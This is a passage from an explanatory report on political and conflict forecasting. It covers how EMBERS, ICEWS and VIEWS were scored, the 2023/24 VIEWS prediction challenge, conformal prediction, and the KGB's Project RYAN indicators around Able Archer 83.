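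An alert's quality is scored from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for date, place, type of event and group. Suppose EMBERS emails an alert on 4 May that teachers will march peacefully over wages in Guadalajara on 10 May. They march on 12 May in Zapopan, another city in the same Mexican state, the march turns violent, and a newspaper reports it on 13 May.

- Date: two days out, so 1 − 2/7 = 0.71.
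- Place: country and state right, city wrong, so 2/3.
- Type: protest and reason right, violence wrong, so 2/3.
- Group: right, so 1.

The match scores 3.05. Its lead time is nine days, because the programme counted from the alert to the newspaper report. An alert sent during a march, a day before the newspaper reported it, therefore also had a positive lead time.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that EMBERS alerts had an average quality score of 3.11 for one month, with a lead time of nearly nine days. They found that 69% of alerts matched a protest and 82% of protests matched an alert. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) later compared the results with IARPA's targets.

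| Measure | Month 12: target / result | Month 24: target / result | Month 36: target / result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |
| Match quality (0–4) | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |

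EMBERS easily beat its lead-time target but missed its quality target every year, though by less each time. IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*, the agency's own summary, gives an average lead time of eight days for unrest across the programme, which is consistent with EMBERS's lead-time result.

### How much the scores are worth

Precision and recall are less impressive than they look, because protests in Latin America are common. The ten countries had hundreds a month, so under the looser rule an alert for a protest somewhere in Brazil in a given week had a good chance of matching one. A match still scores two-thirds of a point if the date is a full week off and the city, reason and group are all wrong.

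EMBERS is better judged against a simple model that projected the past three months' protests forward. It scored about 0.4 points higher than that model on quality under the looser rule, and 1.0 higher when places had to match within 300 kilometres. The advantage was nearly 0.5 in months of exceptional unrest, when a government would most want a warning, and close to nothing in some quiet months.

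The probabilities were weaker. IARPA's probability score is one minus the Brier score, so the 0.76 in the 2014 paper is a Brier score of 0.24. Since 69% of the alerts matched a protest, putting 69% on every alert would have scored about 0.21, which is better. At month 36 the gap was smaller, 0.12 against 0.11 for the same kind of constant forecast. The comparison is slightly harsh because nobody knew the 69% in advance, and alerts with higher probabilities did match more often. But an analyst could not have taken the percentages literally.

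Much of EMBERS's lead time came from reading announcements. Unions and parties publicise their marches, sometimes weeks ahead, and the planned-protest model collected the notices. This is useful, since no embassy can follow every union's website in ten countries. In June 2013 a rise in bus fares set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. The 2014 paper claimed success in forecasting their rise and fall, but Muthiah and colleagues conceded two years later that the system had missed the start and caught only the later growth. Nobody had announced the first wave, so the model had no notices to collect.

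Other failures came from how EMBERS processed text. When around a million Brazilians marched against President Dilma Rousseff in March 2015, EMBERS badly underestimated the number of protests. The team had recently switched to a new program for reading dates and had made its Portuguese rules by translating the Spanish ones, which didn't work well enough. In Mexico, protesters chose 1 December 2014, the anniversary of the president's inauguration, and wrote it on Twitter as "#1Dmx". EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest but missed the cities and the scale because it could not read the hashtag as a date.

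The team also found that using only news and blogs lengthened the lead time by 30% but cut recall by a third, while using only social media shortened the lead time by 55%. Goodman's headline, *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter*, therefore overstates Twitter's contribution.

Goodman also wrote that EMBERS accurately predicted the impeachment of Paraguay's president in June 2012. EMBERS only became operational that November, so this cannot have been one of the forecasts that MITRE scored. In AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, a Lockheed Martin manager said that analysts using ICEWS had forecast a possible political crisis in Paraguay three months before the impeachment. That may well be true, but without a published probability or a list of the other countries flagged that month, nobody can tell how good the forecast was.

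Warnings this specific could also help a government suppress a protest. Muthiah and colleagues acknowledged the danger but thought that forecasts could help rulers address grievances early, and might even help some dictatorships move towards democracy by showing them what citizens wanted. This seems optimistic, because an alert that names a city, a date and a group is at least as useful to police who want to arrest the organisers.

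### What became of the systems

According to AFCEA, ICEWS had grown by about 2015 to 100 models covering 177 countries, with several models forecasting each kind of event and a statistical method combining their forecasts. The military adopted it as a permanent programme, and a classified version became part of a planning network at US Strategic Command. Lockheed Martin called the system "validated" in *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, but outsiders cannot check how the classified version performed.

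Lockheed Martin's team put the ICEWS event data on Harvard's public data archive in 2015. Schrodt (2020), in *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict*, reported that the CIA-funded task force was by then paying for the data, which were updated publicly every week and went back to 1996. He also faulted them because Asia still supplied a disproportionate share of the events, the government did not release the original news texts, and the coding program was secret, so other researchers could not find out why it coded a report as it did. In 2023 a newer dataset called POLECAT replaced the series. Douglass (2024), in *Introducing ICBe*, presented another alternative, built from detailed written histories of international crises, and reported that it captured more events, and more accurately, than existing datasets.

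EMBERS's programme, Open Source Indicators, ended in April 2015, but a year later the system was still running around the clock and had expanded beyond Latin America. Brookings' *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020) still cited it as an example of an American forecasting system. Its developers seem to have last published scores against an independent record in the 2016 paper, and there is no public sign that any agency has scored it this way since.

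## VIEWS and the published forecasts of armed conflict

Outsiders can check VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, far more easily than ICEWS or EMBERS. Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run it. According to ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities in armed conflict* (2022), the system uses only public data, and the team has published new forecasts every month since July 2018. The forecasts now estimate how many people armed conflict will kill in a given place and month, up to three years ahead, but do not cover leaders' intentions. PRIO researchers published an earlier set of forecasts in 2011, which has a longer record.

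### Nine years of forecasts from 2011

The 2011 forecasts gave the probability of internal armed conflict for every country in every year up to 2050. The statistical model used poverty, education, the size and ethnic make-up of the population, and past conflict in the country and its neighbours. The team used historical data to estimate the chances that a conflict would start, continue or end in a given year. They then simulated the future year by year, so that a conflict in the simulated 2015 raised the risk for that country and its neighbours in 2016.

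Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Civil War?*, compared the forecasts for 2010–2018 with what happened. Nygård and Hegre were evaluating forecasts they had helped produce, but the forecasts had been in print for years and the conflict data were public. The original article, *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, had reported a backtest that fitted the model to 1970–2000 and forecast 2007–2009. The table compares the two evaluations, with some of the backtest figures taken from PRIO's *Conflict Prediction*.

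| Cut-off for predicting war | Wars caught, backtest | Wars caught, 2010–2018 | False positive rate, backtest | False positive rate, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 79% | nearly 70% | 8.5% | 3.5% |

At the 50% cut-off, the model identified less than half the share of wars that it had in the backtest, but it also raised far fewer false alarms. With the cut-off at 30%, the live forecasts did about as well as the backtest had at 50%, which suggests that the model still ranked countries well but that its probabilities were too low. The team had forecast that the number of conflicts would fall steadily, halving by 2050, but the number rose during the 2010s.

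Suppose 30 of 170 countries are at war in a given year. At the 30% cut-off, the model would correctly flag about 21 of them and wrongly flag about five of the 140 at peace, so four in five alarms would be right. In the CIA-funded task force's test, only 7% were right, mainly because its question was harder. The task force tried to predict the start of instability, while the PRIO model also predicted whether existing wars would continue, and many of its successes were probably continuing wars.

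The model missed the wars in Libya and Syria in 2011. Nygård and colleagues credit it with predicting a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the one in Sri Lanka, although Sri Lanka's army had already defeated the Tamil Tigers in May 2009. They found that the model was good at separating countries that have civil wars from countries that never do, but weaker at predicting when a war would start. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021), the academic version of the evaluation, adds that the model did worse on small conflicts than on major ones and missed some broad regional shifts.

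### How VIEWS works and how it has scored

VIEWS forecasts deaths in "state-based" conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. Its outcome data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which compiles death counts from news and other reports. VIEWS makes forecasts for every country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for grid cells of half a degree, about 55 kilometres across at the equator.

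VIEWS's inputs include past violence, economic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions. OPSI, the OECD's observatory of innovation in government, counted 535 million data points covering more than 250 variables and more than 30 years. Separate groups of models handle different sets of variables, and VIEWS combines their forecasts. The combination accounts for differences between the factors that matter a few months ahead and those that matter several years ahead.

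Until 2022, VIEWS forecast only whether violence would occur. Its forecasts did not distinguish a border skirmish from a battle that killed a thousand people, so the team switched to forecasting the number of deaths.

The VIEWS team was the first to check its live forecasts. Hegre (2020) evaluated those for July 2018 to December 2019 and found that they did well compared with a backtest on 2015–17. The same article forecast near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo up to 2022, an easy prediction that proved correct. It also reported some signs of falling risk in Cameroon and Mozambique, but insurgents captured the Mozambican port of Mocímboa da Praia in August 2020.

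PRIO (2025) reported that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. These scores are hard to judge because wars tend to last for years, and PRIO did not report how many countries a forecaster would have got right by repeating the previous year's list.

For 2026, PRIO published these central estimates for the three countries at the top of the list.

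| Country | Deaths forecast for 2026 | Deaths recorded in 2025 when PRIO published |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 28,300 | 59,600 |
| Palestine/Israel | 7,700 | about 14,000 (January to October) |
| Sudan | 4,300 | about 7,200 |

All three forecasts were well below what UCDP had already counted for 2025. PRIO acknowledged that VIEWS tends to be conservative, partly because each forecast is an average over possible futures. If a war might end, the average includes some futures with few deaths, so it will be too low if the war goes on. The Sudan estimate had also more than doubled within a month, probably in response to the mass killings when the Rapid Support Forces took El Fasher in late October 2025.

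PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) lists the UK, German and Canadian governments as users of the forecasts but explains that, because of political sensitivities, they rarely tell the VIEWS team how they use them. The team knows more about a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to build the forecasts into a scheme that would release money before a conflict causes a food crisis. False alarms would then cost money, so calibration would matter more than it does on a dashboard.

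### The 2023/24 prediction challenge

A forecast that gives only an average can hide a warning of a possible disaster. For example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths. So in 2023 VIEWS, with funding from the German foreign ministry, invited researchers to forecast whole probability distributions.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which thirteen teams submitted 24 entries. The main task was to forecast conflict deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025, for countries, grid cells or both, using data up to April 2024. The organisers posted the forecasts before the period began, so no team could adjust its entry to fit events. Because a single year gives too few cases for a reliable ranking, the teams also ran backtests for 2018–2023, forecasting each year using only data up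 to October of the year before.

#### The scoring rule

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no questions to quantities. For every possible death toll x, the scorer asks whether the real toll was x or lower. The forecast gives this a probability, F(x), and the answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The CRPS adds up the squared gaps for all values of x:

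CRPS = Σ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])²

Here y is the actual toll, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if y is no greater than x and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute difference between that number and the actual toll.

Hegre and colleagues work through an example with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, A's gap is 0.1 for each toll from 0 to 100. Squaring each of these 101 gaps and adding the results gives 1.01.

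| Outcome | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 1.01 | 30 |
| 101 deaths | 81.81 | 30 |
| Average | 41.41 | 30 |

B scores better if the two outcomes are equally common, but in the real data 87% of country-months have no deaths. If the other 13% each had 101 deaths, A would average 11.5 and B would still average 30. A forecaster can therefore get a good score by being nearly certain of peace almost everywhere, as long as they give realistic forecasts for a few countries at war.

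Deaths are also heavily concentrated. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tested a new model against VIEWS, counted 77 countries with at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166 of those deaths. A large error in one such country can outweigh small errors in dozens of others.

For this reason the organisers added two secondary scores. One rewards a forecast for the probability it gave to the correct range of deaths, such as 26–50 or 101–250, so that a miss in a huge war cannot dominate the score. The other penalises a forecast by the width of the range it gave as 90% likely, plus 20 times the distance by which the actual toll fell outside that range.

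#### The simple benchmarks

The organisers compared the entries with some very simple forecasts. These are the CRPS results for countries in the historical tests.

| Benchmark | Average, 2018–2023 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies anywhere | 56.84 | 120.97 | 53.54 |
| The last recorded month repeats itself | 158.16 | 131.02 | 678.96 |
| Each of the country's past 12 months is equally likely ("Conflictology") | 49.36 | 124.00 | 50.36 |
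| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.17 | 120.25 | 52.72 |

The score for a forecast of no deaths anywhere is the average number of deaths per country per month. Forecasting a repeat of the last known month did very badly in 2023, probably because of Ethiopia. The war in Tigray was extremely deadly in October 2022, the last month of data, and ended with a truce in early November.

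In 2022 the best of the four benchmarks was the random draw from the whole world, which uses no information about the country. The simple methods' largest errors came almost entirely from Ethiopia and Ukraine. Conflictology was best on average, but its score was only 13% lower than the score for predicting no deaths anywhere. For grid cells, that same prediction scored 0.45, matching the best of the other benchmarks to two decimal places.

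Conflictology also led the live test in the standings PRIO published in February 2025. None of the 24 entries had beaten it in the overall ranking for either countries or grid cells. Two statistical models were close behind for countries. One sorted each country into states of conflict and estimated the chance of moving between them, and the other was Patrick Brandt's model of death counts. For grid cells, the closest was a set of decision-tree models from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), their developers' paper, reports that these models predicted where violence would happen better than when.

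These standings cover only part of the forecast year, and PRIO's benchmark might lose its lead over the full year, since a method that copies the past twelve months does best when wars neither start nor stop. The organisers added Conflictology after the challenge began, on the advice of the scoring committee, and did not use it for the official scoring. One team, Drauz and Becker, had been using the same idea from the start. Still, it is sobering that none of the entries, which included neural networks and models that used news topics, clearly beat a calculation simple enough to do in a spreadsheet.

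### Why new wars are hard to forecast

The result is less surprising given the previous VIEWS competition, in which teams forecast changes in the number of deaths. Most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change, and even the sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

Recent violence is the best predictor of more violence, so the standard scores are misleading. Suppose 30 of 170 countries are at war this year, and next year two of the wars end and two new ones start. A forecaster who copies this year's list catches 28 of next year's 30 wars, or 93%, and wrongly flags only two of 140 peaceful countries, for an AUC of about 0.96. Yet this forecaster misses both new wars, which are the ones a warning system is meant to catch.

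VIEWS has the same weakness. In slides from a 2023 talk, its director, Håvard Hegre, wrote that the model works well for current conflicts, where most of the violence happens, but that forecasting onsets "is very hard" (Hegre, 2023). He rated the importance of some of the model's inputs, giving conflict history 0.877 and democracy and infant mortality, two of the task force's main variables, about 0.12 each.

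*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) forecast violence from conflict history alone and reported an AUC of 0.93 and an average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.27, close to the best VIEWS combination. Those scores are good for an event as rare as violence in a single grid cell. But a model with no other input can distinguish between long-peaceful countries only by whether their neighbours are fighting.

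The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh have focused on these countries. Income and other slow-moving variables help little there, but news coverage changes every month, even in places that have had no fighting for decades. Their method sorts the text of a very large number of news articles into a small set of topics, such as the economy or the courts, and records each topic's share of a country's coverage. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then searches for changes in the mix that have tended to come before violence. This can distinguish between countries that would get the same score from their conflict history alone.

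The gain is hard to see in the overall rankings. Mueller and Rauh's team entered the 2023/24 challenge with a random forest that used conflict history and 15 news topics, and PRIO did not name it among the front-runners in February 2025. But a CRPS averaged over all countries mostly reflects the death tolls of big wars, so a model that was better at anticipating small new conflicts would score only slightly better. Hegre's slides propose giving more weight to onsets when training VIEWS, which seems sensible, and the same could be done when scoring it.

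### Other public systems

Mueller and Rauh's group publishes forecasts for more than 170 countries and about 65,000 grid cells at conflictforecast.org. ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST), which forecasts the number of violent events up to six months ahead. The European Commission's Global Conflict Risk Index uses structural data to estimate the risk of violent conflict one to four years ahead, so it is closer to the task force's model than to VIEWS.

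The systems are hard to rank because they forecast different things. VIEWS forecasts deaths, CAST forecasts events, and the Global Conflict Risk Index gives a probability of conflict. A country with many small armed clashes and few deaths could rank high on CAST and low on VIEWS without either being wrong. The explanations that come with the forecasts may matter to users as much as the numbers. Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, notes that CAST lists the variables driving each forecast and that ConflictForecast shows which news topics have raised or lowered a country's risk.

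### Neural networks, pattern matching and conformal prediction

Researchers have recently made progress in forecasting the details of existing wars. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase 2025), a working paper by a member of the VIEWS team, treats conflict history as a film in which each month is a frame, each grid cell is a pixel, and the number of deaths sets the pixel's brightness. A neural network learns from past frames to forecast the next 36 months. One part of the network detects spatial patterns, such as fighting that spreads from a town to its surroundings, and another tracks change over time. The network runs many times with random parts switched off, and the spread of the resulting forecasts gives a rough measure of uncertainty.

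The network beat VIEWS's earlier models on all the tasks in the paper. This was a backtest on 2016–2018, run long after the events, and the network learned only from data on past conflict.

Schincariol's own model, ShapeFinder, looks for past episodes that spread across the map and over time much as the current one has, and forecasts from what happened next. It was more accurate than VIEWS's archived forecasts for 2022 and 2023. Along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells and ShapeFinder in each of eight, while seven cells actually passed that threshold. The VIEWS forecast was in effect a blurred version of the previous year's map. But ShapeFinder starts by finding zones with deaths in the previous 12 months, so it improves forecasts of where an existing conflict will go but offers little help with new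 ones.

Conformal prediction deals with a different weakness, that a model's stated uncertainty may be wrong. In the simplest version, a researcher collects a model's past errors and finds the margin that would have covered 90% of them. Adding and subtracting that margin from each new forecast gives a range that should contain the truth at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor. The guarantee depends on the new cases being like the old ones.

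The guarantee is also an average over all cases, which is a serious problem for rare events. Since 87% of country-months have no deaths, a range of "exactly zero" for every country would be right 87% of the time but miss every war. PRIO's team has published a version called bin-conditional conformal prediction, which sets the margins separately for different sizes of death toll, so that accuracy in peaceful countries can't make up for failures in violent ones.

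In *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction to sequences of states, such as peace, escalation and war. They add a possible future to the end of a country's history and shuffle blocks of the combined sequence without changing the number of moves between states. If the proposed future looks too unusual compared with the shuffled versions, they reject it. The forecast is the set of futures that remain.

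The method has trouble with countries that have been in the same state throughout the data, a case so common that Basarkar and colleagues examine it separately. Suppose a country has always been at peace and the proposed future ends with its first month of war. With no earlier wars to shuffle, the algorithm uses a random number instead. At the 90% level it accepts that future nine times out of ten, whether the real risk is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The guarantee still holds on average, but for such a country the forecast gives almost no information about whether a war is coming.

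## Project RYAN and the Soviet search for signs of a nuclear attack

VIEWS and the American systems before it forecast violence but left leaders' intentions out. Project RYAN was about intent. The KGB began it in 1981 to find out whether the United States and its allies had decided to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", *raketno-yadernoe napadenie*. (Some documents add the word for "surprise" and call it VRYAN.)

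Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched the project at a conference of senior officers in May 1981 and told them that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war. Soviet commanders remembered Germany's surprise attack of June 1941, and they also worried about the American Pershing II missiles that NATO planned to put in West Germany from late 1983. Soviet planners believed that these missiles could reach Moscow and would cut their warning of an attack to about eight minutes, although the missiles' range was too short.

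The fullest Western account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that campaigns for declassification, published the report after seeking its release for twelve years. Many of the report's sources were blacked out in the released version, which makes some of its most striking claims hard to check.

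### What officers had to report

The KGB sent its first formal instructions to its posts in the United States and, within a month, a shorter version to those in Western Europe. In February 1983 the London post received a "permanent operational assignment" with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to locate evacuation sites, watch the places where leaders would take nuclear decisions, check stocks in blood banks, and monitor the heads of churches and banks. Moscow expected seven to ten days to pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. It wanted a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new.

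Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, smuggled these instructions out. He and a co-author later printed only the first page in facsimile, but documents from other archives support his version. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces files from the Stasi, the East German security service, that include a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators, some of which are listed below.

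| Area | Signs to watch for |
|---|---|
| Politics | Unusually full car parks at the White House; officials abruptly leaving dinners |
| Military | More maintenance work on missiles; protective suits for troops |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering the East; embassies destroying documents |
| Civil defence | Large blood drives; spot checks on fallout shelters |
| Economy | Big transfers to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

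The KGB monitored car parks and blood banks because it had no agent close enough to an American president to report a decision to attack. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks the KGB's list of warning signs suited an earlier age, when countries needed weeks to mobilise. But a third of America's strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert, and the rest could be ready at short notice. He suggests that the KGB was drawing on memories of the German invasion in 1941, and that some indicators, such as the slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would prepare for war. Many of the signs could also appear when no attack was planned, since hospitals need blood in peacetime.

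By 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree. Fischer found no sign that either service had ranked or weighted them, or decided how many would amount to a warning. Grabo's objection to ticking off lists fully applies here.

Officers sent their reports to KGB headquarters in Moscow, usually without naming their sources. Czechoslovak and East German intelligence also contributed. In 1984 the KGB set up a division with 300 planned posts to evaluate the reports, and fifty officers kept watch there around the clock. The files include monthly summaries from August 1986 to April 1989, but there is no known summary for November 1983, the most important month.

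### The computer model

According to the Board, the KGB developed a computer model in the mid-1970s, put it into service in 1979 and ran it alongside the search for indicators. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model.

The model contained 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not have a list of them, but understood that they covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The model expressed Soviet power as a single number, with American power fixed at 100. The KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo once a month.

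| Soviet power (US = 100) | What the KGB took it to mean |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The reading by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical; below this, the Soviet Union was dangerously inferior |

The KGB had at first hoped that the score would improve as Soviet technology advanced, but it fell. The Board's report gives no score for any earlier year, so it doesn't show how fast. The Board also recorded a claim, from a redacted source, that the Soviet Union would strike first within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. But it found no evidence that the Politburo had based plans on the model, and admitted that the model's influence on the Politburo was unclear. It suspected that a number from a computer would appeal to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

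The model measured only strength. The KGB inferred intent from it by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might be tempted to attack. The score could therefore approach the danger line without anyone in Washington wanting war. If the score stood at 45, a 12.5% rise in American power with no change in Soviet power would have lowered it to 40 (45 ÷ 1.125). An American economic boom or a poor year for Soviet industry would have moved the score in the same direction as new American missiles.

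The model may not have worked as the Board described. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Miles uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. Its experts were arguing about which data to include, and as late as 1986 Warsaw Pact officials thought the technology needed significant improvement. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, warned in 1984 that, judging by past Soviet experience, the computer plans might not be carried out.

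These accounts may describe two different pieces of software. Adding up economic and military strength is much easier than judging thousands of scattered reports from abroad, so the KGB could have had a working model of strength years before it could process the indicators by computer. Gordievsky also mentioned a large model of the balance of power, but said it was in the Ministry of Defence.

### Reports that confirmed their own premise

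The officers in London who worked on RYAN did not believe that an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong to think the United States was preparing for war. They kept reporting because Moscow had asked for signs of war, and officers at a post that found none looked lazy.

In early 1984 the London post reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised the report. That March the post took a story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. Without sources or context, a news story could look to Moscow like secret confirmation from an agent.

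Headquarters told officers what to look for, they found it, and headquarters took their reports as grounds for demanding more. Gordievsky called this a "vicious circle". It is an extreme case of fitting new evidence to existing beliefs, a habit that the political scientist Robert Jervis described.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that Moscow thinks there is a 1% chance that NATO is preparing an attack. Officers in London have orders to find a blood drive, so they will report one 90% of the time if an attack is coming and 80% of the time if it is not. Such a report is very weak evidence, and should raise the odds of an attack by a factor of only 1.125 (90 ÷ 80). But an analyst in Moscow who wrongly assumes that the report would arrive only 10% of the time in peacetime will, after each report, raise the odds by a factor of 9 (90 ÷ 10).

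| Reports received | Analyst's estimate of an attack | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 45% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 88% | 1.4% |

The calculation treats the reports as independent, which further overstates their value as evidence, since several could come from the same newspaper story. Collecting more reports makes the error worse. Correcting it requires knowing how often the same signs appear when no attack is being prepared, and the KGB seems to have had no count of ordinary blood drives for comparison.

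The KGB and the Stasi tended to discount evidence against RYAN's premise that the West might be preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Both had good agents at NATO headquarters and knew that NATO had built its crisis procedures to detect a Warsaw Pact attack in time to defend against it. But they concluded that NATO could use the same procedures to prepare an attack.

Much of this story rests on Gordievsky and on one KGB post, but the Stasi files show that others also worried that the indicators could mislead them. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, discussed this risk with Wolf, who wrote that they had to keep checking whether a crisis really existed.

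### Able Archer 83

Every autumn NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a command-post exercise called Able Archer. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, at a tense time. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive. The exercise also differed from earlier ones in that NATO tried out new release procedures and moved its simulated forces through every stage of alert instead of starting at the highest.

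The Soviet response was unusual. According to the Board, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Soviets stopped most flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, but still flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its posts urgent telegrams reporting a nonexistent alert at American bases and suggesting that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

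American commanders did not know how tense Moscow was. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board considered this decision lucky, because he had received no guidance about Soviet fears.

In May 1984 US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war and that their talk of it was mostly propaganda. The Board thought the agencies had been far too sure. It wanted analysts to set out the main explanations (propaganda, a Kremlin power struggle, genuine fear) and weigh each by its likelihood and by the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Genuine fear could have deserved the most caution even if it was the least likely of the three, because provoking a frightened nuclear power could start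 a war.

### What the archives show

The Board concluded that the fear was real and that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, who edited a collection of documents on the exercise, goes further and argues that the Soviet Union feared Able Archer might be an actual attack. Miles thinks this danger is a myth.

There is good documentary evidence of a general Soviet fear of a sudden attack. The KGB's annual reports for 1981 and 1982 list detecting such an attack among its main tasks, and the instructions of February 1983 show the same concern. Jones points out that the KGB's catalogue of indicators also includes large exercises and changes in nuclear communications, both of which NATO carried out that autumn. But the catalogue dates from November 1984, a year after the exercise, so it can't show what anyone thought at the time.

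The documents on Able Archer itself mostly support Miles's view. An East German military briefing written beforehand described the exercise's script, in which NATO used nuclear weapons, and explained that the script did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. The Czechoslovak military report covered the exercise in little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, the Stasi's best spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo discussed domestic matters when it met on 15 November. In early October, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, had told the Stasi that the central decisions on RYAN had not yet been made.

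Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill that autumn. In 1981 he had told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Miles also notes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, which would be odd if commanders feared an attack. According to the Board, aircraft stayed grounded until 10 November, so Miles's point depends on a difference of about a day. No copy of Gordievsky's telegram has turned up.

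Miles's case has gaps as well. The KGB's archives remain closed, and retired Soviet officials who deny that there was a scare had reasons to play it down. The East Germans did not begin systematic RYAN reporting until 1985, so their calm in 1983 is weak evidence of the mood at KGB headquarters. The vicious circle could also have arisen without a finished computer system, since it needed only anxious superiors and obedient officers.

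There is strong evidence that Soviet leaders feared American intentions in the early 1980s, but only weak evidence that they mistook the Able Archer exercise for an attack. Nobody has produced a document showing that they considered striking first in response to it. The Board found the depth of Soviet concern over the exercise "difficult to gauge".

### Scoring RYAN

The nuclear first strike that the KGB was looking for through RYAN never came, and Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, says the West had never contemplated it. Every rise in the alarm, whether from the indicators or the computer, was therefore false. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, recalled that the regular reports amounted to statements that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Those reports were correct, but anyone could have made the same correct prediction without gathering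 intelligence.

The KGB published no probabilities and the surviving files contain none, so a Brier score cannot be calculated for RYAN. Nobody can know whether the system would have detected a real attack, because none occurred.

Under the model's premise, American superiority invited an attack. If that were true, the danger should have grown as the Soviet Union weakened. By 1991 the Soviet state was collapsing and the score would presumably have been well below 40, but the United States still did not attack.

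By early 1985, according to the Board, KGB officers no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously, but the reporting continued. In September 1987, a monthly summary of signs of a sudden nuclear attack included NATO's elimination of intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The KGB closed the project in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

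## Predicting leaders' decisions with the CIA's Policon model and chatbots

The KGB's computer model measured strength, and its users assumed that a strong enough United States might attack. In the 1980s the CIA was using Policon, a program that starts from the differing aims of the people involved and forecasts how they will settle a question, such as what the Philippines will do about US military bases. Outsiders can check such an assessment of intent, because the government eventually adopts one policy or another. The CIA also built an in-house version called Factions. Policon's designer, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, defends its record in *Judging Judgment* (2010).

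### How the model works

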